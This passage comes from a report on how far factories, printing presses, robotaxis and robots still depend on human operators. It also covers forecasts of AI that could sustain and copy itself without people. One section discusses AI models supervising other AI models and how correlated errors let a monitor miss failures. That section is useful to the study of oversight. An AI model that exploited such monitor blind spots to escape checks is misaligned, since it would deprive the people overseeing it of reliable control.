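A brick that needs 40% of the available force scores 0.6. A brick scores 0 if it needs more force than the joint can provide or if its forces don't balance, and the program then rejects the design. The program repeats the calculation for the half-built object, because a bridge that stands when finished may collapse during construction. The robots may therefore add the bricks in a different order from the one BrickGPT generated. In a study with more than 20 participants, Liu and colleagues found that the system greatly reduced the manual effort of turning an idea into a brick model.

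Neither system builds anything with a motor, a wire or a screw. The RoboBuilder agents designed machines with motors and gears, but people assembled them. A robot that could build those designs would have to thread an axle through several beams and mesh gears without seeing inside the frame. With such a robot, toy machines, at least, could go from design to testing without a person doing the physical work.

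### A printing press

Companies build large printing presses in much smaller numbers than humanoids. Two of the main manufacturers, Heidelberger Druckmaschinen (Heidelberg) and Koenig & Bauer, are German.

In a sheet-fed offset press, each colour has its own printing unit. A metal plate on one cylinder carries the image in ink and transfers it to a rubber blanket on a second cylinder, which presses it onto paper held by a third. A fast press prints 18,000 sheets an hour, or five a second. The colours have to line up to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, or the picture looks blurred.

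Production starts in a foundry, where workers cast the heavy side frames and cylinders in iron, which absorbs vibration well. Both companies have run their own foundries, so they have more closure at this stage than a firm that buys its castings. People prepare the moulds, supervise the melting and pouring, and check the cooled castings for cracks and cavities.

Machine tools then cut the frames and grind the cylinders to within thousandths of a millimetre. This is the easiest stage to leave unattended. Once an operator has clamped a casting in place and loaded the program, a computer-controlled machine can cut it for hours, and robots or automated pallets can bring the next one. People still set up new jobs, replace worn tools and investigate when a measurement drifts.

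Assembly takes much more handwork. Fitters lower the cylinders between the side frames and install gears, bearings, inking rollers and the small grippers that pass each sheet along. They connect the cables, hoses and air lines, many of which run through places that are hard to see and reach. They also adjust the parts relative to one another, because a press made of good parts can still print badly if two cylinders are slightly out of parallel.

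The company then prints test sheets, and specialists examine them for blurred dots, stripes and colours that have shifted. A large press is too big to move in one piece, so a crew separates it into sections. At the customer's site, installers level the sections, join them, reconnect everything and print more tests, often on the customer's own paper. After that, the printing firm's staff take over running the press.

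In the mid-2020s Heidelberg had about 9,500 employees and Koenig & Bauer between 5,000 and 6,000, according to their annual reports. These totals include research, sales and service as well as production, so dividing them by the number of presses wouldn't give the labor hours needed for each press. But they show that both companies are still far from production without people, even with precise machine tools and automated stores.

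One reason is that automating a task has a fixed cost. Suppose a company spends $F$ on the fixtures, grippers and programming for one assembly task, and this saves $h$ hours per machine at a labour cost of $w$ an hour. Ignoring the running costs, the investment pays for itself once the number of machines $n$ reaches:

$$n = \frac{F}{h \times w}$$

If the equipment costs €300,000 and saves two hours of work per machine at €50 an hour, the company has to build 3,000 machines to recover the money. A line like the one at Liuzhou would build that many in 500 hours, or about three months of single shifts. A factory making 200 presses of that type a year would need 15 years, and its engineers would probably have changed the design by then.

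Custom orders further reduce the number of identical presses a factory builds. If customers can choose between 4 and 10 printing units, up to two varnishing units, two kinds of dryer, three kinds of paper feeder, and whether the press turns the sheet over to print the back, there are 7 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 252 possible presses. With 200 orders a year, most versions would come up less than once a year. A robot following a fixed procedure would need a new procedure for nearly every order, while a fitter can read the order and fetch a different set of hoses.

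Manufacturers already reduce this problem by building presses from standard units. An eight-colour press has eight printing units, so 200 such presses have 1,600. In the example, a task done once per unit would pay back its €300,000 in less than two years. Joining the units, routing the long cables and correcting the test prints would still vary from order to order.

Robots that need less preparation would change the calculation more. If a general-purpose robot could install a cylinder after receiving the drawings and a few demonstrations, $F$ might fall from €300,000 to €3,000, and the investment would pay off after 30 presses. ZhaoFeng bought humanoids for much the same reason, but its robots needed about 15,000 rounds of practice to reliably load parts for bearings. A press cylinder can weigh hundreds of kilograms, and dropping one would cost far more than dropping a bearing part.

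## Human operators of machines in service

A printing firm may run a press for decades after installation, and somebody has to operate it throughout. Manufacturers now describe some presses, taxis and robots as autonomous, but people still work with all of them, often remotely or in depots that customers never see.

### A press that runs until someone stops it

An offset press earns nothing while operators change it over from one job to the next. Traditionally, they swapped the plates, washed the rubber blankets, cleaned the ink ducts, adjusted the air jets that separate the sheets, moved the guides that line them up, and printed test sheets until the colours were right. The press did each step only when somebody started it.

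In 2016 Heidelberg reversed this with an approach it calls "Push to Stop". The press works through a queue of jobs and starts each step itself, and the operator presses a button only to interrupt it. Stephan Plenz, a Heidelberg board member, said in Printweek's *Heidelberg brings autonomous printing to Drupa* that the machine would do this "wherever possible", and compared it to self-driving technology. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, this is roughly the step from level 5 to level 6, where the computer no longer waits for approval.

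Print Business' *Go for Push to Stop by Heidelberg* describes a program called Intellistart that arranges the steps between jobs, which include cleaning the ink ducts, washing the blankets and setting the air and the guides. Another system measures the colours on the moving sheets and corrects the ink. The queue groups jobs that use the same paper and format, and the operator can move a rush job forward. Newspaper presses have similar controls. At the desk described in ABB's *MPS Control Console* (2019), the operator can reorder the queue and has to acknowledge alarms.

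Heidelberg calls only some of this autonomous. Its *Push to Stop* (2016) offered "autonomous printing" to commercial printers who change jobs often, and "navigated printing" to packaging printers with complex jobs. In navigated printing, the software works out the quickest sequence and guides the operator through it. According to a later Heidelberg page, the navigated version is available on all the company's Speedmaster presses, and Intellistart defines every step of a job change without an operator. A person still has to carry out some of those steps.

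The purpose, according to Print Business, is to raise each press's "overall equipment effectiveness", the share of its theoretical output that it actually produces, from about 35% to the 70–80% that the best firms reach. A press that can print 18,000 sheets an hour would go from an average of 6,300 good sheets an hour to about 13,500. If the crew stayed the same size, the human work per sheet would fall by more than half. Druckmarkt's *Finger weg* ("Hands off") reported a smaller early gain of 20% among the first firms to test the approach.

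Much of the remaining work is moving materials. Heidelberg's *Push to Stop*, a page on the company's website, explains that plates must reach the press undamaged, in order and on time, and that every manual "touch point" on the way is a source of error. Paper is heavier to move. A 70 by 100 centimetre sheet of ordinary brochure paper weighs about 80 grams, so a press at full speed uses over 1.4 tonnes an hour. Someone also has to clear torn sheets, clean what the automatic washers miss, and find out why a stripe has appeared. Heidelberg's *Digital transformation* describes augmented-reality tools that guide press operators and service technicians through such jobs. These tools would have no market if presses ran without operators or technicians.

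Robots and driverless vehicles have taken over some of the carrying. In one Heidelberg system that ME Printer describes, an unattended vehicle takes printed sheets to a folding machine, which reads a barcode and starts the right job by itself. This removes six steps from the old workflow. But the machine folds about 15,000 sheets an hour, and its operator has to move a bundle of nearly 3 kilograms every 12 seconds, or about seven tonnes in an eight-hour shift. Heidelberg then had to develop more equipment to reduce the lifting, because a tired operator would have slowed the machine.

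### Driving a robotaxi and advising it

A robotaxi has no operator with it during a trip, so any human help comes over a radio link. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. The important difference in their answers is between advising the car (remote assistance) and driving it (teleoperation).

Waymo, the largest American operator, says its staff only advise. A car that encounters something ambiguous sends a query to an agent, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggestion. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says an exchange typically takes seconds and the car resolves the vast majority of queries before an agent answers. A senior team deals with collisions, the police and towing. That team can also prompt a car stranded on a fast road, next to the hard shoulder, to move off the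 road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had done so only in training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any moment, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, some of which they may spend waiting. This comes to less than two minutes per ride, whereas a human taxi driver is busy for the whole ride.

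These figures leave out most of the people who keep the cars running. In its letter, Waymo also mentions mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and depot managers, and describes the remote agents as a relatively small part of the staff who support the fleet.

Other companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its staff can't steer, brake or accelerate a vehicle remotely. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort. Tesla's letter says that an operator may take over a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, then drive it at up to 10. This allows the operator to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

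A count of remote interventions would show how much the cars depend on this help, but all seven companies refused to supply one, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would mislead because its cars answer so many themselves. That is a good reason to publish instead the number of requests in which the car would have stayed put without an answer, since only those count as interventions under the broad definition.

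Advice can also be dangerous. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The agent's mistake led to this illegal manoeuvre even though the car was driving itself and could refuse the advice.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the front seats. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported the first public rides without them on 22 January 2026, in "a few" vehicles. The next day, Hurd's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) reported that monitors were following in other cars. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi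 fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In Dallas, Tesla's Model Y taxis have run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

Tesla reported 3.1 million miles driven without a monitor between 22 January and 18 October 2026 in its safety report, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). In early December the company claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether this includes supervised rides. It probably does, since the total is more than three times the unmonitored mileage the company had reported six weeks earlier.

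In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars still carry a safety driver. TecnoAndroid attributes this to the law, but Waymo's cars drive in San Francisco without one, so the law doesn't require every company to have a safety driver. A critical newsletter by Motorhead (2026), *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, reports that Tesla's teleoperators intervened five times in federal crash reports. Those reports cover only crashes, so they can't show how often the operators intervene on other trips.

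### General-purpose robots

People hope that a general-purpose robot will do many jobs, such as folding laundry and loading a dishwasher. This is much harder to do without human help than a taxi's single job. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) compared the best robots of any shape on 14 tasks. They found that robots that move around are already in commercial use, while most robots that have to handle objects remain in the laboratory.

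Navigation is easier because small errors matter less. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. Even so, wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

The review's examples show people doing whatever the robot can't:

| Task and robot | Stage | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed goods in a warehouse (Amazon's Vulcan) | Commercial use | Step in when the robot can't handle an item |
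| Unloading boxes from containers (Boston Dynamics' Stretch) | Commercial use | Bring the robot to the right place |
| Taking out the rubbish (Loki Robotics) | Limited, even in the laboratory | Close the bag and steer the robot through many unusual situations |
| Cooking (Zippy) | Early research | Peel and cut the ingredients |
| Assembling a shelf (University of California, Berkeley) | Early research | Drive in all the screws |

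A robot's reliability depends heavily on how uniform the objects it handles are. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention and a success rate of 99.4%. Physical Intelligence, another robot company, reports a success rate of 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of difficult household tasks, including turning a key in a lock. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time.

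Whether a 1% failure rate matters depends on how serious each failure is. A warehouse can send a dropped book to a person at the end of the line, but people would soon stop using a household robot that broke one plate in a hundred.

Rivière and Denain regard transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, as the main obstacle. Most demonstrations show a robot in the setting where it trained. In one exception, a robot from Physical Intelligence folded 50 items it had not seen before, in a new home. A factory can do without transfer by keeping everything in the same place, but a family can't be expected to retrain its robot after buying a new duvet.

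Speed matters less, because robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but can work longer. In a 20-hour day, a robot that is three times slower does nearly seven hours of human work, and one that is ten times slower does two. Even the slower robot is useful at home if nobody has to stay and watch it, because it can work while everyone is out.

Later evidence, from 2026, is mixed. Stanford University's AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). But the roboticist who set the household challenges told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He added that training for each task takes hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations. The robot may then do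 the task alone, but a new task could need another operator and hundreds more demonstrations.

### How many operators a fleet needs

When machines ask for help, the average number of operators who are busy at any moment is:

$$A = M \times r \times h$$

Here $M$ is the number of machines, $r$ is the number of requests each machine makes per hour, and $h$ is the number of hours each request takes. Suppose a company has 1,000 delivery robots, each robot makes two requests an hour, and each request takes a minute and a half, or 0.025 hours. Then $1{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.025 = 50$ operators are busy on average.

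Fifty people would not be enough, because requests don't arrive evenly. If the robots get into trouble independently of one another, the number of simultaneous requests varies by about the square root of its average. A common rule of thumb adds twice that amount as a reserve:

$$N \approx A + 2\sqrt{A}$$

This gives 65 operators on duty, which is enough all but a few per cent of the time. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time workers, so the company would need about 273 employees before allowing for holidays.

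A large fleet needs a relatively smaller reserve of operators. A fleet of 20 robots would keep one operator busy on average but need three on duty, or about one for every seven robots instead of one for every 15. A company can therefore raise its ratio of robots to operators by enlarging its fleet, without changing the software.

The square-root rule fails when one event affects many machines. Suppose a power cut leaves 800 of the 1,000 robots needing help at once, and each case now takes three minutes. The 65 operators can help 65 robots every three minutes, so the last group waits 36 minutes. To help every robot immediately, the company would need 800 operators, more than 12 times its usual staff. If the robots then reach another dark crossing and need help again, the queue may never clear.

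On 20 December 2025, a blackout put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human operator. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The company told its fleet to pull over, then returned the cars to their depots in waves.

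Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault, and called the event an "operational management failure". The waiting cars also got in one another's way. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that operators may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. Extra staff alone would not clear the street in that case.

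Companies can limit such surges without hiring hundreds of people. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo had begun a software update to give its cars more information about regional power cuts. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available taxis if necessary. Waymo's approach works only for kinds of emergency that someone has anticipated, and Zoox's leaves some customers without a ride.

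### Would better AI leave nobody to employ?

The argument for removing operators altogether is that as AI improves, machines send fewer requests to operators, so fewer operators are needed, and if the trend continues, the number reaches zero. Waymo's experience supports the first step, as the company reports that improvements in its software have substantially reduced requests per mile.

For the fleet of 1,000 delivery robots, the staffing formula gives these results, with fractions of a person rounded up:

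| Requests per robot per hour | Operators busy on average | Operators on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 65 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 1 |

The first thousandfold improvement reduces the number of operators from 65 to one. That operator is still needed after the next thousandfold improvement if some requests can't wait until morning. The operator would be busy for three minutes an hour at 0.002 requests per robot, and for only about four hours a year at a hundredth of that rate. Paying a salary for so little work would give the company a strong incentive to share the operator with another fleet or let the robots wait.

 

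That last operator remains because of rare failures. If robots encounter a serious, unforeseen situation once every million working hours on average, a single robot would probably never encounter one, but a fleet of 1,000 working 12 hours a day would encounter about four a year.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the operator of an automated system has a difficult job. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest ones. Operators' skills fade without practice, yet taking over from a failing machine requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in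 operator training.

Her point about skill applies well to presses. An operator who spent years setting ink by hand can tell why a colour has drifted, but one who has only watched the queue may not be able to. She worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. Her point about attention applies more to a safety monitor who sits through hundreds of uneventful trips than to Waymo's agents, who answer requests instead of watching cars and retrain every six months. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, extends the same worry to office workers who supervise AI agents.

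Bainbridge shows that removing most of an operator's work makes the rest harder, but not that the rest can never be removed. She accepts that a process should shut itself down automatically when stopping is simple and cheap. A delivery robot can usually stop at the kerb, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Aurora similarly claims that its lorries should pull over safely if no remote worker responds. But a stopped machine still has to start again, and the San Francisco blackout showed that many cars stopping safely can block a city.

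She also expected people to remain because some tasks cost too little to be worth automating and the public may reject a risky system with no human in it. Laws can also keep people involved. Zoox's letter cites Californian training requirements for remote staff, and Markey's office has announced a bill on where such staff work, their qualifications, the delay on their connections and what companies must report. Legislators write such rules on the assumption that operators exist, but they could change them once they trusted the machines, so the rules are weak evidence about what AI can do.

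### AI as the supervisor

A stronger reply to Bainbridge is that the operator could be an AI too. It would not get bored. During a power cut, a company whose computers and network still worked could start 800 copies of it, so handling the surge that overwhelms a human control room would require only computing time.

Anthropic has tested a version of this with robot arms. A language model supervised a movement model, which turned camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Newer supervisors were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail, and less likely to approve everything. The strongest supervisors helped on tasks that the movement model could not do alone, but even with them it did slightly worse on tasks that it could already do. This is early evidence that AI can take over some supervision, though supervising a robot arm in a test is very different from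 supervising a taxi at a dark crossing.

A supervisor is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the machine. Suppose a robot misjudges 1 crossing in 1,000 and a supervisor misses 1 error in 100. If the errors are unrelated, 1 crossing in 100,000 goes wrong. But if both are models trained on similar data and neither recognises a flooded road, the supervisor will not catch the robot's errors on flooded roads.

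Somebody also has to notice when the supervisor fails, and Bainbridge raised the same problem about alarms. A second AI watching the first would need watching too, but nobody watches the last manager in a control room either. A company could reasonably stop adding supervisors once the remaining risk was lower than with people in charge. To show that, it would need the intervention records that robotaxi companies currently keep private.

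### Fewer operators, none on site, none at all

"No operator" can describe very different arrangements. Push to Stop mainly aims to reduce the number of operators per unit of output, since the same crew prints more on each press. A Waymo car on a trip has no operator on site, but it has remote agents and mechanics at the depot. Tesla's Cybercab goes further by having no steering wheel or pedals, so a passer-by could not drive it out of the way.

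NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where no one could clean its solar panel or replace a blade. It had to fly itself because signals take minutes to arrive from Earth, but it still relied on human operators there to plan its flights.

A robot vacuum cleaner has no control room or remote staff. Its owner empties the bin, cuts hair out of the brush and frees the machine when it gets stuck under the sofa. The manufacturer can truthfully report that it employs no operators because owners do this work themselves.

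## Whether AI and robots could soon make and maintain themselves

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, defines the most extreme form of production without people by imagining that every human died tonight. If that happened, robot vacuum cleaners would stop once their bins filled up, and the computers that run AI systems would stop when power stations failed.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 5 January 2026) defines the term as a set of AI systems, together with their physical infrastructure, that could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if everyone suddenly died. In the terms used for factories, its closure would be complete. The AI systems would have to use robots to keep the electricity on and replace worn-out equipment. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres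 and power stations.

Ability alone would not meet the definition. If robots could repair power lines but electricity companies still sent people to do it, there might be too few robots to keep the grid running after the people died. Cotra considers this requirement useful because she expects companies to automate such work as soon as they can.

Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten, although AI clearly lacked the necessary abilities at the time. She kept to ten years in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a June 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, was 50 years away. He gave a 10–20% chance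 that AI would never become self-sufficient.

Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three milestones that machines could reach in any industry. They reach "adequacy" when they can produce any output without people. Farming hasn't reached it, because output would fall to zero if people stopped farming today, no matter how many tractors there were. Machines reach "parity" when losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Chess programs have reached supremacy, since a human partner makes them play worse.

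The concept of self-sufficient AI is close to that of adequacy in the industry that makes AI. The machines could be slow and wasteful and still pass Cotra's test, as long as they built equipment faster than it wore out.

### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough note, the research organisation Forethought describes how an economy might reach the point where AI and robots make and maintain themselves. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Forethought divides it into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

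In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI system advises each of them as they work. Forethought expects output to double because workers become more productive, triple because organisations are better run, and double again because office workers move to manual jobs. Together, these gains would multiply today's physical output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. The estimate looks generous, because the threefold gain comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and some top firms may produce more because they own better machines.

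Robots then take over the physical work, and their number doubles repeatedly. One of Forethought's two estimates of the doubling time is based on how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night under expert direction might do six times as much, and it would cost about $100,000:

$$\frac{\$100{,}000}{6 \times \$40{,}000} \approx 0.42\ \text{years} \approx 5\ \text{months}$$

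New factories for all these robots would cost extra, especially if companies built them in a hurry, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year or less, because AI would replace expensive human planning. The main text also gives a figure of about a year, though one passage in an appendix gives a few years. Both figures assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

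In the nanotechnology stage, tiny machines would copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that living things can reproduce that fast, but nobody has engineered a machine that does.

The argument that all this could happen soon has five premises:

- AI will do the engineers' thinking.
- Robots will match human hands.
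- Factories will produce enough robots, chips and materials.
- AI will learn or bypass the unwritten knowledge of skilled workers.
- Owners will choose to remove people.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be $0.8^5$, or about 33%. But excellent AI engineers would also help to design hands, expand factories and work out how machines behave. If the first premise stayed at 80% and this help raised the other four to 95%, the total would be about 65%. These percentages are only illustrations. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about the extent to which better AI would solve the physical problems.

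### Will AI do the engineers' thinking?

Language-model agents can already design small machines, but their designs rarely meet every requirement of a realistic product. The agents are more capable at programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasting group defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Such a company would value AI at least as much as its engineers for this work, but might still want both. The definition doesn't cover the design of mechanical parts such as gearboxes or brakes.

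In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guesses that if AI agents had to replace every human AI researcher now, progress would stop within weeks. But she expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and thinks parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said AI would probably surpass the best human experts in the early 2030s at everything people can do remotely from a computer.

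Other forecasters who take AI seriously expect this to take much longer. A researcher writing for Epoch AI gave a median estimate of about 20 years for AI to fully automate remote work, and noted that most people would consider even that aggressive.

Some engineering work also has to be done in person. The RoboBuilder agents needed people to take the physical measurements used to correct their simulator. Without people, an AI engineer would need robots to take such measurements, so this premise partly depends on the next one.

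### Will robots match human hands?

Lee accepts that companies already make humanoid robots, but thinks they handle objects much worse than people do. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised an argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that existing sensors can't record the touch signals a robot would need to learn from. She also gave the usual reply, that self-driving cars have cameras worse than human eyes but compensate with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure and infrared sensors.

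Cotra suspects that robots' software is a bigger problem than their hands. Robots can do some chores only when a person controls them remotely, which supports her view because the body is the same either way. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cites Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for handling objects are trained with only about 1% as much computing power as leading models in other fields. The models are held back by a shortage of data, which companies could collect much faster once more robots were at work.

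Robots may also be able to gather some of this data without human demonstrators. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, NVIDIA software that has physical robots run the same loop of experiment and correction that software agents use.

Tesla's experience suggests hardware matters too. In October 2026 the company announced it had started making production-quality Optimus robots in Fremont, California. But its management says the hand is still the hardest part to perfect, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* ("Musk wants 20,000 Optimus robots a week") reports that the robots' durability and performance on open-ended tasks also need more work.

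Lee considers durability at least as important as dexterity. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Durability also determines how many robots a factory can keep in service. If factories make $Q$ robots a year and each lasts $L$ years, the number in service eventually settles at:

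$$N = Q \times L$$

Building 5 million robots a year would sustain a fleet of only about 96,000 if each robot lasted one week, 10 million if each lasted two years, and 50 million if each lasted ten years. Lee's rough guess is that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of human bodies for physical work. If robots replaced them one for one, short-lived robots could not do the job even at this rate of production.

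### Can factories make enough robots?

The most detailed estimate comes from Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI dated 22 April. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because the numbers are small and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots was about 81,000 a year and doubling every 10 months. Production of robotic arms, an older product, was about 570,000 a year and doubling only every eight years.

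Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. For comparison, they look at earlier surges in demand. The last column below divides the growth rate after each surge began by the rate before it:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
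| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

They consider accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2 the most comparable. In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and production is doubling every nine months. Doubling every nine months means growing 2.52 times a year, so three years of accelerated growth would give:

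$$200{,}000 \times (2.52 \times 1.4)^3 \approx 9\ \text{million}$$

$$200{,}000 \times (2.52 \times 2.2)^3 \approx 34\ \text{million}$$

Their published range is 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Parts and factories would probably keep production below that. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current supply would allow at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought reducers. Cameras and batteries are plentiful by comparison.

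More dexterous hands would make the reducer shortage worse. Tesla's design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière reply that many warehouse and factory jobs don't need such hands, and that reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

New factories take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Allowing for both limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. All these figures assume that robots have already become good enough to cause the jump in demand.

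Other counts broadly fit the fast trend, but their totals differ. For 2025, WAM's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) gives about 13,000 humanoids, somewhat fewer than Epoch AI's count. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide, and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* gives over 22,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone.

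The two research firms behind the lower counts expect 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids in all of 2026, while doubling every six months from 16,000 would give 64,000. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). For 2030, however, the research firm that WAM quotes forecasts only half a million, a third of the lowest figure that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable.

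Tesla's plans are much more ambitious. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports a target of 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. That is just over a million a year, twice as many as Denain and Rivière think the whole world could make with the current supply of reducers. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) ("Tesla has started series production of Optimus humanoid robots in California") reports that the company still has to debug about 10,000 components and production parts, and that supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets are limited. Tesla has not published how many robots it has made. In early December Musk estimated that Optimus would reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production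 Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

Production would still need people even under the highest of these forecasts. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and they mostly do not consider robots that build robots. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with some 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to work in them.

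### Can AI learn what skilled workers know?

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down (tacit knowledge), such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs is profitable. She also expects future AI to learn much faster, so it could read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

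Training the AI before the workers leave is the more convincing answer, at least for chip factories. If workers wore cameras and followed AI advice, as in Forethought's opening stage, the system would record much of what they did, though it might miss what they felt with their hands. Learning by trial and error after they have gone is riskier, because the AI would have to learn each job before the spare parts ran out.

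Collier asked about the many suppliers further up the chain. A special training programme may be worthwhile for a chip factory but not for a small firm that makes one valve for the factory's pumps. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps, much as language models learned many office tasks at once. The ZhaoFeng humanoids were far from general-purpose, since they needed long practice just to load bearing parts.

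### Will owners choose to remove people?

Cotra thinks competition will push AI companies and their suppliers to automate everything they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. Suppliers that were slow to automate could lose work to AI companies that built their own factories.

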